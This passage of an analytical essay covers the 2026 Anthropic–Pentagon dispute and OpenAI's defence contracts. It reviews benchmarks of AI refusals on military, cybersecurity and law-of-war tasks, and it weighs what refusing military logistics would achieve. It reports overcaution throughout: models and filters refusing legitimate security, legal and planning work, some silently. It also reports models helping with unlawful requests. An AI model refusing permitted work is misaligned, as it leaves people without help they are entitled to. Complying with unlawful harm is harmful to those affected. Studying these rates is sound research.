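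The two courts describe these events very differently. In Lin's court, the government repeatedly cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial Claude. The district court found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dispute about the operation began with a comment by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

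Katsas and Lin also disagreed about motive. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years without punishment, and that the Pentagon acted only when the company rejected a contract term. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the "nub of this dispute was contractual". Lin thought the timing suggested that Anthropic was punished for speaking publicly, because the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement, while the private negotiations were still going well.

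Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law didn't authorise the action at all, so she never reached the question of free speech. She objected to how the government used its power, which doesn't imply that the Pentagon had to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. Frazier (2026) makes a similar criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, although Congress had described a different kind of threat.

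On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

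### What the case means for logistics

Anthropic and the Pentagon never disagreed about logistics. Anthropic was willing to let the Pentagon use Claude for payroll and truck parts, and its two bans, on certain weapons and surveillance uses, did not rule out planning ammunition routes. The talks had begun over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, so the dispute over those bans kept Claude from supply clerks whose work the bans would rarely have affected.

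The case still matters because the Pentagon objected to the supplier having a say, whatever the subject. Michael wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law". Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power" over operational decisions. Katsas took up the same worry, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

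All of this would apply more strongly to a model that refused logistics. Anthropic banned only two uses, for which it thought Claude was unsafe. A ban on logistics, personnel and IT work would cover most of what GenAI.mil's users do every day, nearly all of it lawful. The Pentagon rejected the two narrower bans, so it would be very unlikely to accept this one.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its own deal for the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day Hegseth's deadline ran out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI lists three red lines in it: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound very similar to the terms the Pentagon had just refused to accept from Anthropic.

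One possible explanation is that OpenAI's red lines add little to the law. The Intercept argues that the wording ultimately permits any use the government considers legal, and Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival that had just won the business. If Lin is right about the motive, a simpler explanation is that OpenAI had not embarrassed the Pentagon in public. The released papers don't show which explanation is right, because the government blacked out the whole section on "System Oversight".

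The agreement also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer there could set up tools for fuel deliveries and intelligence on the same day, which would make it hard for the company to supply only routine work.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Another document, an amended version of OpenAI's 2025 contract, suggests that the Pentagon wanted to limit refusals by the model itself. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that it promises "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The document doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

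OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed the language in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with the company.

The government's account of whether the document was final changed several times. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told the reporters a few hours later to disregard that, and eventually said it was not the final version. Neither side has produced the final text. The equivalent section of the February agreement has the same heading, but everything under it is blacked out.

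The denials may well be true, since contracts go through many drafts and agencies sometimes release the wrong documents. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.) But OpenAI's own explanation confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since a health agency needs a model that will discuss dangerous diseases and a supply unit needs one that won't refuse a request just because it mentions ammunition.

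### Who should answer for military decisions

Hegseth argues that the president and the American people should decide what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". Khlaaf partly agrees, though she worries that military models have too few safeguards. She told The Intercept that companies now make decisions about warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including what guardrails should constrain a state.

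In his public statement the day before Hegseth's post, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, a company that limits its own product leaves the government free to use another one. The government had that freedom in February, when the Pentagon had three other suppliers. It would have much less if every leading developer trained its models to refuse logistics, because the companies together would be deciding whether an elected government could use the technology for its army's ordinary work.

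The democratic argument also has less force when voters can't find out what their government has agreed to. It took a lawsuit to obtain the contracts, and much of the text is still secret. But company limits written into the same contracts are just as hidden, so secrecy is a reason to publish the terms rather than to let the company choose them. The argument also applies only to governments that answer to voters, so it gives a company no reason to defer to a junta that wants help with its payroll.

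### The right to decline

Even the Pentagon's supporters accept that a supplier may turn down work. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, writes that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a "mission-critical" vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses". Lin held that the Pentagon, in turn, may choose whichever supplier it likes.

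Anthropic can answer that it reserved very little control, since it couldn't see or stop what the Pentagon did with Claude, and that Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The harder question is what happens to a company that refuses. Anthropic told Lin's court that the full set of measures against it could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warns in its petition that the appeals ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

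Katsas answers that the Constitution doesn't require the Pentagon to continue a contract it considers dangerous. That seems right about the contract, but the designation also lets the department stop other contractors from using Claude in their work for it, which a customer who switches suppliers can't do. CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company thinking of refusing all military logistics would have to consider that. However, Anthropic's case began with a public quarrel over an existing contract, and a firm that had never sold to the Pentagon might attract less attention.

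### When the law is out of date

An "all lawful purposes" standard prevents misuse only where the law does. Amodei argues that legislators wrote the surveillance rules when nobody could analyse everyone's data at once, so a use can be legal only because they did not foresee it. The Pentagon's standard leaves Congress to close such gaps. Anthropic also wants more regulation, so the two disagree mostly about what should happen until Congress acts. A contract can prohibit such a use immediately, but it applies to only one supplier, and the Pentagon can sign with another the same day.

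This argument gives little support for refusing logistics work. Armies ran payrolls and forecast their need for spare parts long before AI, and legislators knew they did. The conscript call-up system may be an exception, because a legislature that passed a conscription law when officials missed many evaders might not have wanted software that finds all of them.

### Who knows enough to decide

Companies also know little about military operations. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, and when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he didn't know. A company with so little information is badly placed to judge which fuel shipments serve a legitimate purpose. The 2025 contracts allow the Pentagon to brief the companies on "operational missions and threats", but the Pentagon chooses what to tell them.

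Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals came from understanding how its models behave and where they fail, not from "second-guessing" the military. This is a good argument for company limits on autonomous weapons, since a developer may well know better than a general how often its model misidentifies things. For logistics, it supports a much narrower limit. If Claude tended to miscount artillery shells, Anthropic should warn the army or decline that task until it had fixed the problem. Nobody claims that models are too unreliable to help with payroll. The case for refusing payroll work rests on a moral judgment about armies, on which a developer has no special expertise.

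### Declining before and during an operation

For an army, a company that won't sign a contract is very different from a model that won't answer a question, though these arguments often treat them as the same. If a company declines in advance, the army buys other software or keeps its old system. But a supply officer who is rerouting fuel around a destroyed bridge when the model declines may have nothing else to use.

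| Objection | Company declines in advance | Model declines during an operation |
|---|---|---|
| Help may stop without warning | Doesn't apply if the terms are clear | Applies, unless tests revealed the refusal |
| Elected governments should decide | Weak while other suppliers exist | Stronger, because the army is already relying on the model |
| The supplier doesn't know enough | Applies to judgments about wars, less to judgments about its own model | Applies most, because the model has only the conversation to go on |
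| Nobody answers for the decision | Executives can answer to courts, customers and the press | Nobody at the company decided that particular case |

Katsas's fear of a sudden shutdown belongs in the right-hand column, but Anthropic's two bans belonged in the middle one. They were promises by the customer, and Claude would not have stopped working if the Pentagon had broken them. Katsas had some reason to worry about the model itself, because Anthropic trains Claude to follow general principles as well as specific prohibitions, and nobody can be sure how it will apply those principles to an unfamiliar request. He called the model "still unpredictable" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

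Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operations. But if Michael's account is accurate, his objection was reasonable, because an officer would have to depend on a supplier's judgment during an attack. Any exceptions would therefore have to be written into the contract beforehand.

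A model that refused all military logistics would be less of an operational danger than one that refused only some. The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before installing it, with prompts that imitate real work. Testers would quickly notice a blanket refusal, and the department would choose a different model, so the effect would be much the same as declining the contract. A model that plans food convoys but stops when it reads that the trucks also carry shells might pass the tests and fail in the field. The finer moral distinctions that philosophers recommend are therefore the riskiest to leave to training, and a developer that wants to apply them to an army it knowingly supplies should put them in the contract.

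A company can negotiate terms or decline the work only when it knows it is dealing with an army, and it may not know this when a quartermaster uses an ordinary business account. For such users, the model's refusal may be the only limit available. The objection that armies rely on the model is also weaker here, because an army that runs its fuel supply on an undeclared account never obtained a promise that the model would help.

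## What models refuse in practice

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI models refuse ordinary military office work. Researchers have tested models on combat, cybersecurity and the law of war, and their results give some idea of what triggers a refusal. In these tests, models refused some lawful requests and complied with some unlawful ones.

### Questions written by veterans

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known test, run by EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds military models. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions for it without help from AI. The main question writer had spent 20 years in the Special Forces. The questions had to be realistic and common, but also ones that a model was likely to classify as unsafe.

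The researchers asked 31 public models the questions. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, another model classified the reply as a refusal, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an honest lack of information. The researchers counted blank replies separately because these probably came from a filter rather than the model. Every other reply counted as an answer, including any useless reply that contained none of the listed phrases.

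The researchers used the phrase search because the judging model alone often marked full answers as refusals. The content apparently triggered the model's own safety training. With the search in place, three different judges agreed on at least 98.6% of replies.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
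| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Response rates vary widely, and not only between companies. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied at once but 16.6% when it reasoned first. EdgeRunner's own 20-billion-parameter military model refused 96.7%.

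These figures are very weak evidence of how often models refuse payroll work. The veterans picked questions that models were likely to refuse, so models could refuse 95% of them and still refuse almost no requests about leave forms. EdgeRunner also sells military models and gains if general-purpose ones look unusable. It has released a machine-written set of questions but not the veterans' set, so outsiders can't check how common the veterans' questions are in practice. The companies that made the models in the table have since replaced them.

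FitzGerald and colleagues also had test questions on logistics, personnel and vehicle maintenance, but they used them to measure how accurate the answers were, not how often models refused.

### Staff planning on newer models

The more recent *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gives a very different impression. It tested 20 models on mission analysis, the stage of military planning in which a staff works out its tasks, limits and risks before anyone proposes a plan. The models worked from ten fictional crises, including one in which the United States is protecting Cuban civilians while preparing separate plans for regime change.

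Content filters cut off nine of the 1,020 briefs in the main test. All nine came from Claude Fable 5.1, which lost every brief on one crisis and four of five on another. The text stopped mid-sentence with no refusal message, so a staff officer would not have known why.

Planning an intervention is much closer to the use of force than forecasting demand for brake pads is. If models will plan an intervention, they probably don't often refuse to forecast parts. But the test measured the quality of planning and counted only the filter stops as refusals, so a model that declined in its own words would just have received a low score.

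EdgeRunner used different models and questions from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, and either difference could help explain the gap between their results. The choice of questions probably accounts for much of it, because only one team set out to find refusals.

### Alarming words

Cybersecurity offers better evidence on how wording affects refusals. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, collected 2,390 legitimate requests from a US college competition in which students defend live networks against professional hackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) found that three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. That figure includes deflections and answers too vague to use, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the figure as the rate of outright refusals.

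| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing a computer's weak points) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of other requests. Campbell concludes that models react to vocabulary rather than intent.

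That claim is a bit too strong. The published rates imply that only about one request in 20 contained attack words and that these requests accounted for about one in eight refusals, so something else caused the rest. The rates also fit a comparison of all requests with attack words against all those without, rather than of pairs that differed in a single word, so the requests with attack words may have been for riskier work.

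Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict refusals from attack words and claims of permission. These predictions were barely better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.827. So the models seem to react to how closely a whole request, including any alarming words, resembles a harmful one.

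The models refused more often when users claimed to have permission, for example by saying "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders). They refused 21.8% of requests that made such a claim and 11.6% of those that didn't. Removing the claim from the same requests, without changing the task, lowered the refusal rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. Attackers often pretend to have permission, so models may have learned to distrust anyone who mentions it.

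Lawyers face a similar problem. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that giving small models a legal role raised their refusal rates on criminal-law work by a factor of 2 to 20. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), an earlier paper on the same problem, suggests that military users probably face it too. If so, a clerk who opens with "I work in an army finance office" might get less help than one who only pastes in the broken database code. But nobody has shown this for army clerks, and the legal tests covered only small models and criminal law, which often involves violent crime.

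The cybersecurity comparison applies best to the shared network, since patching a server is a form of system hardening. It may also apply to the ammunition routes, because of the word "ammunition" and the trucks' purpose. Forecasting the need for truck filters looks more like log analysis, which the models never refused.

### Refusals that come from filters

Current models still block a lot of legitimate security work. In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 430 pieces of software with known flaws. For each piece, they asked separately for an explanation of a flaw, a demonstration that it was real, and a working attack. Security experts rated how much each demonstration would help an attacker, and the researchers counted the explanations and the low-risk demonstrations as safe.

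Five of the seven closed models (those the public can't download) refused all the risky requests, both demonstrations and attacks, but also 28% to 62% of the safe ones. The three downloadable models were worse at telling risky requests from safe ones, since each refused at most ten of 1,290 requests.

Nearly all the closed models' refusals (5,586 of 5,614) came from the provider's content filter or an automatic switch to another model, rather than from the model itself. A user at a depot wouldn't notice the difference.

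Stating a purpose had mixed effects. When users mentioned a lab assignment, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of risky requests, down from 54.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. Whether explaining the job helps an army clerk may therefore depend on the model.

### Unlawful requests

A model can also fail by helping when it shouldn't. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, wrote 322 requests for help breaking the law of war, drawing on the 161 customary rules that the ICRC has identified. One asked how to disguise fighters as civilians. Eight models, all since replaced, refused from 88.8% of the requests (Mistral Large) to 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). They did less well when requests used technical language or asked for code.

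Real requests might be less blunt than those. An officer who wants to starve a besieged town could ask a model to reroute the food trucks without mentioning starvation, and this would look like an ordinary logistics request.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to this problem in *WARBENCH*. They gave nine models 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, asked for a course of action, and checked whether the advice was legal.

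| Model | Scenarios refused | Legal compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% |

GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it gave unlawful advice more often. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal is unrelated to legal compliance. That holds for the top three models, but across all nine, the large closed models both refuse more and give lawful advice more often than the small ones. This may only be because more capable models have had more safety training and are also better at applying the law. Three of the nine models also served as judges, which could bias the results.

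The closed models refused every scenario from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the researchers considered the violence comparable. The researchers had removed the countries' names, so if the region caused the difference, the models must have recognised the wars from other details. A rule based on how unjust or brutal a war was would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

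*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about US military rules and found that refusals were rare. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seem to have triggered some of them. A few questions were purely about office procedure, such as how an ethics official should handle a query about a general's financial disclosure form. The test measures whether a model knows a rule, not whether it would refuse a request to break it.

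### The missing experiment

Testing whether models treat armies differently would require sending them the same task from different employers. For example, a hospital, a retailer and an army could each ask for help repairing a payroll database, with identical code and error messages. Each could also ask for a parts forecast for its ambulances, delivery vans or army trucks, using the same figures. Mavi and colleagues paired unlawful requests with lawful ones, and Saebo and colleagues varied the stated purpose, but no published study seems to have varied only the employer.

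The researchers would then add a weapons function to the army's requests. The administrator who wanted a server patched would now want the targeting program on it patched as well, and the depot would forecast parts for a gun's aiming system. Two differences matter:

employer effect = refusal rate for the army − refusal rate for the hospital and the retailer

weapons effect = refusal rate with the weapons function − refusal rate without it

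Including a shop that sells hunting ammunition would also help. If models refuse to plan its deliveries too, the word "ammunition" is a more likely cause of the refusals than the army's involvement.

The test would have to be fairly large. If models refused 1% of the hospital's requests and 3% of the army's, researchers would need about 770 independent requests from each employer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is several times as many as the veterans wrote. Researchers should also record filter blocks separately from refusals and grade the answers, since a model might give the army a worse spreadsheet without refusing.

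| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Low rates for all three employers, higher with weapons functions | Models follow roughly the line in the companies' weapons rules |
| Higher rates for the army on identical tasks | The employer alone triggers refusals, which amounts to a partial user ban that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced |
| Higher rates for the army and the ammunition shop | Wording triggers refusals, and a clerk can avoid them by leaving words out |
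| Low rates everywhere, even with weapons functions | Training doesn't enforce the weapons rules, so companies depend on filters, contracts and closing accounts |
| High rates for all three employers | The tasks themselves cause refusals, whoever asks |

Someone who accepts the argument from logistics would want high refusal rates on all of the army's requests. A small employer effect wouldn't satisfy them, because a model that repairs the army's payroll one day and refuses the next isn't applying anyone's principle. For someone who thinks armies should get ordinary help, even a 3% refusal rate could matter during an operation.

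Any developer could run this experiment cheaply, and so could the Pentagon, which at one point asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". For payroll and truck parts, refusal rates would probably be low for all three employers. Half a million people use GenAI.mil nearly every day, so widespread refusals of office work would be hard to miss, though the models there may have looser safeguards than the public versions. Results for the shared network are much harder to predict, because security filters already block so much legitimate work for civilians.

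## What refusing would achieve and cost

Even if supply and office work for an army contributes to serious harm, it doesn't follow that a model should refuse it. Some people would refuse simply to avoid taking part in the harm, even if the army could get the same help elsewhere, and a company can have the same reason. But the third premise of the argument from logistics amounts to a rule for training models that a great many people use, and it makes sense to judge such a rule mainly by the harm it prevents and the problems it causes.

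### How long it takes to replace a model

The Pentagon learned in 2026 how hard it is to replace a model it relies on. Until then, Claude had supplied the language-model features of Maven Smart System, the command and targeting platform that Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes Emil Michael's admission that the department was "single-threaded on one vendor" and couldn't easily switch on another model inside its classified networks.

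President Trump's order of 27 February gave agencies six months to stop using Claude. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals* lists the companies that agreed to supply classified networks instead, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. By 11 September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The switch took roughly seven months, which is a long time during a war but short compared with how long a payroll system stays in use.

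Office work is much easier to move to another model. DefenseScoop reported that GenAI.mil now offers ChatGPT and Grok as well as Gemini, so a clerk whose request Gemini refuses can try the other two in the same portal.

China's army, which the leading American suppliers won't serve at all, has sought Chinese models instead. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), an Indian news agency's account of a US congressional report, describes an October 2024 notice seeking the Chinese developer Zhipu's GLM models for use on a military office network. In May 2026 the army wanted four Chinese model families that could write software with no internet connection. In a July notice it sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help produce medical records. FDD (2025), another Washington think tank, relays a newspaper report that the army was using DeepSeek in hospitals and for personnel management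 by March 2025.

These are open-weight models, so the army or its contractor can run them without the developer's help. Private firms won most of the contracts examined in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025). Training the models to refuse doesn't offer much protection either. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), one of two committees behind the congressional report, estimates that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

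A licence doesn't stop a determined army either. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how Chinese researchers adapted Llama into ChatBIT, a tool for intelligence analysis and mission support, although Meta's terms banned military use at the time. The researchers didn't report whether ChatBIT entered service, according to Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*.

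Most of this evidence shows what the Chinese army wanted to buy, and little of it shows what works. Cheung and Lau found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek in six months, on a platform that publishes about 25,000 notices a day. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, which suggests that many were experiments.

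The substitutes may also be worse than the originals. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents in which researchers used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train their own. This suggests that it is hard to keep a model away from an army, but also that the researchers found the American models useful. The difference in quality probably matters for an agent that maintains a large network. An ordinary open model is good enough to forecast truck parts, as is a good deal of software from before ChatGPT.

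### Google's refusal in 2018

Refusing can still slow an army down, even if the army eventually finds another supplier. The best-known attempt to refuse military work began when Google's staff learned that the company was helping Project Maven analyse drone video. Hundreds signed an open letter and several resigned. On 1 June 2018 an executive reportedly told employees that Google wouldn't seek to extend the work, and six days later the company published its AI principles, according to the Arms Control Association.

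In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Katrina Manson's history of Maven, Kraus (2026) calls this a "major setback" for the project. But Google's algorithms stayed in use in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019, and another company maintained them after that. Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped its Maven work. Microsoft and Amazon were happy to take Google's place, and Palantir became the main contractor. One person on the project told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life", so the protest may have helped a firm with far fewer doubts about military work.

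The protest helped produce a norm, since Google's principles ruled out weapons work for almost seven years. But the norm bound only Google. By May 2026 the company had signed another Pentagon AI contract, and Nolan (2026) wrote in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees' leverage looked limited.

Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 may have had a similar effect. OpenAI might not have published its own red lines if nobody had made an issue of such limits. In both disputes, many people already objected to the disputed use. Very few object to an army paying its soldiers on time, so a company that refused payroll work would find it much harder to start a norm.

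A joint refusal by all the leading American developers would be harder to get around, but also hard to sustain, because any company that withdrew could take the others' business. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that the Pentagon earmarked more than $5.8 billion in one fiscal year for work with nine AI firms. A joint refusal would also mostly slow the United States and its allies, since China's army can download Chinese models.

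### A worked example of a filter

Even if nobody could get around a refusal, a model would still have to refuse the right requests. In an invented example, an AI company receives 10,000 requests from armed forces, and 1% of them would contribute to serious wrongdoing. A filter stops 80% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 10% of the other 9,900. Another model then answers three quarters of the harmful requests that the filter stopped.

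harmful requests stopped = 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 80

legitimate requests refused = 10,000 × 0.99 × 0.10 = 990

harmful requests prevented = 80 × (1 − 0.75) = 20

The company refuses about 50 legitimate requests for each harmful one it prevents. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row, where the model refuses everything.

| Assumption | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful requests prevented | Legitimate refusals per request prevented |
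|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 80 | 990 | 20 | about 50 |
| 10% of requests are harmful | 800 | 900 | 200 | 4.5 |
| Only 1% of legitimate requests refused | 80 | 99 | 20 | about 5 |
| A quarter of stopped requests met elsewhere | 80 | 990 | 60 | 16.5 |
| 95% of stopped requests met elsewhere | 80 | 990 | 4 | about 250 |
| Model refuses all military work | 100 | 9,900 | 25 | 396 |

Refusing everything blocks five more harmful requests than the filter does, but it also blocks 8,910 more legitimate ones. That is a poor trade unless the five are terrible, which they might be. If one of them is for the timetable of a massacre, blocking it is well worth delaying a few thousand spreadsheets.

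The calculation slightly overstates the filter's harm to legitimate work, because people with legitimate requests can go elsewhere too. If three quarters of them do, only about 250 tasks remain undone and the rest are just late. But someone planning a crime may try harder to find another model than a clerk with a leave form would. If 90% of the harmful tasks but only half of the legitimate ones are completed elsewhere, the filter prevents eight harmful tasks and leaves 495 legitimate ones undone. The assumed error rate of 10% isn't too high, given how often security filters have blocked safe work.

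Someone who accepts the argument from logistics will object to the 1% figure. On that view, every request adds to the army's force, so all 10,000 are harmful and no refusal is a mistake. That may be nearly true for an army whose whole purpose is an unjust war, but far from true for one repelling an invasion. The share of harmful requests therefore depends heavily on which armies are asking, and a company can change that share by choosing its customers before it trains any model to refuse.

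### Project Maven and the drift towards combat

Another argument for refusing office work is that it leads to more harmful work. On this view, payroll may be harmless in itself, but a company that starts with payroll ends up helping to choose targets.

Maven is the usual example. In March 2018 a Google spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the company's technology for the project "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Two years later the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing Maven Smart System for targeting. In 2022 the corps used it to pass Ukraine the locations of possible Russian targets, as many as 267 on one day, according to Kraus. In 2026 the system helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

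"Non-offensive" turned out to be a bad description of where the project was going. But Maven differed from office work from the start, because finding vehicles in drone video is already close to finding targets. Special forces in Somalia were trying out the software by the end of 2017, before Google made its statement. Google left before the targeting tests began.

Claude is a later and better case because it is a general tool. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring the model to classified networks. In Maven, language models do plain paperwork, answering questions about documents and helping staff look up the rules on sharing secrets with allies. CSIS also describes them searching thousands of detections for patterns, and cites an anonymous official who credits them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed. By March 2026 Claude was supporting the strikes on Iran, according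 to The News' *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report.

There are three ways that ordinary work might lead to combat use, and the evidence for them differs.

*Technical reuse* means that an army uses the same software for a new purpose. Claude in Maven is good evidence that this happens. Putting everything on one platform makes reuse easier, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. China's army may be doing something similar. MyInd's *China's PLA integrates AI-powered DeepSeek in military healthcare, training* reports that Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher, thinks trials of DeepSeek in hospitals and training let the army fix problems before riskier uses. Still, refusing payroll requests wouldn't have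 kept Claude out of Maven. The model could already analyse intelligence when Palantir installed it, and its connection to Maven's data brought it near the targeting.

*Commercial dependence* means that a company grows used to military money and finds it harder to say no. Palantir's defence revenue grew by an average of 50% a year over a decade, and a firm in that position is unlikely to turn down its main customer. But Anthropic refused the Pentagon's new terms despite the money at stake. The Pentagon depended on Anthropic at least as much as Anthropic depended on it, which is presumably why Michael promised that the Pentagon would never again rely on a single model.

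*Weakening of limits* means that a company relaxes its own rules over time. This has plainly happened at Google and OpenAI, and Shoker expects more of it, since Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons could lapse once its models become more reliable. It's much harder to show that office work is the cause. Google dropped its weapons pledge years after leaving Maven. In between, it won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, which *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) dates to 2022. Running an army's cloud is ordinary IT support, so this work may have led Google to relax its rules, but the order of events fits just as well with Google seeing its rivals win military business and wanting more of its own.

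### The good that ordinary help does

Armies also do things that almost everyone wants done. After an earthquake, a model that plans truck routes helps get water to people sooner. Soldiers' families need pay to arrive, and medics need the correct blood group in a soldier's record. Better accounts make it easier for auditors to catch officers who sell fuel. A model trained to refuse military logistics, personnel and IT work would refuse all of this unless its developer wrote exceptions, and someone who wanted to move shells could then get help by saying the cargo was water.

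The largest benefit of doing this work is helping a country defend itself. An invaded country has little time to build its own tools, so a refusal might hurt it more than it would hurt an invader that had years to prepare. Supply matters a great deal to a defender that is short of shells, as Ukraine was in June 2022.

The same help can prolong an unjust war or make one more likely. An aggressor that wastes less fuel can keep fighting longer, and a government may be more willing to start a war if its staff say the supplies will last. Nobody has measured how often AI has either effect. In a long war of attrition, better logistics on both sides might only lead to more shelling.

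Claims about lives saved deserve some suspicion too. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later argued that the civilians would have lived if resistance at Google hadn't delayed the project. Kraus compares this argument with the complaint of a Google engineer who had opposed the work: "People always say it will save lives. And they don't really specify how". The claim about Kabul is a guess about software that nobody used there. The case for helping with pay and medical records is more modest, but it doesn't rely on such a guess.

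### Alternatives to refusal

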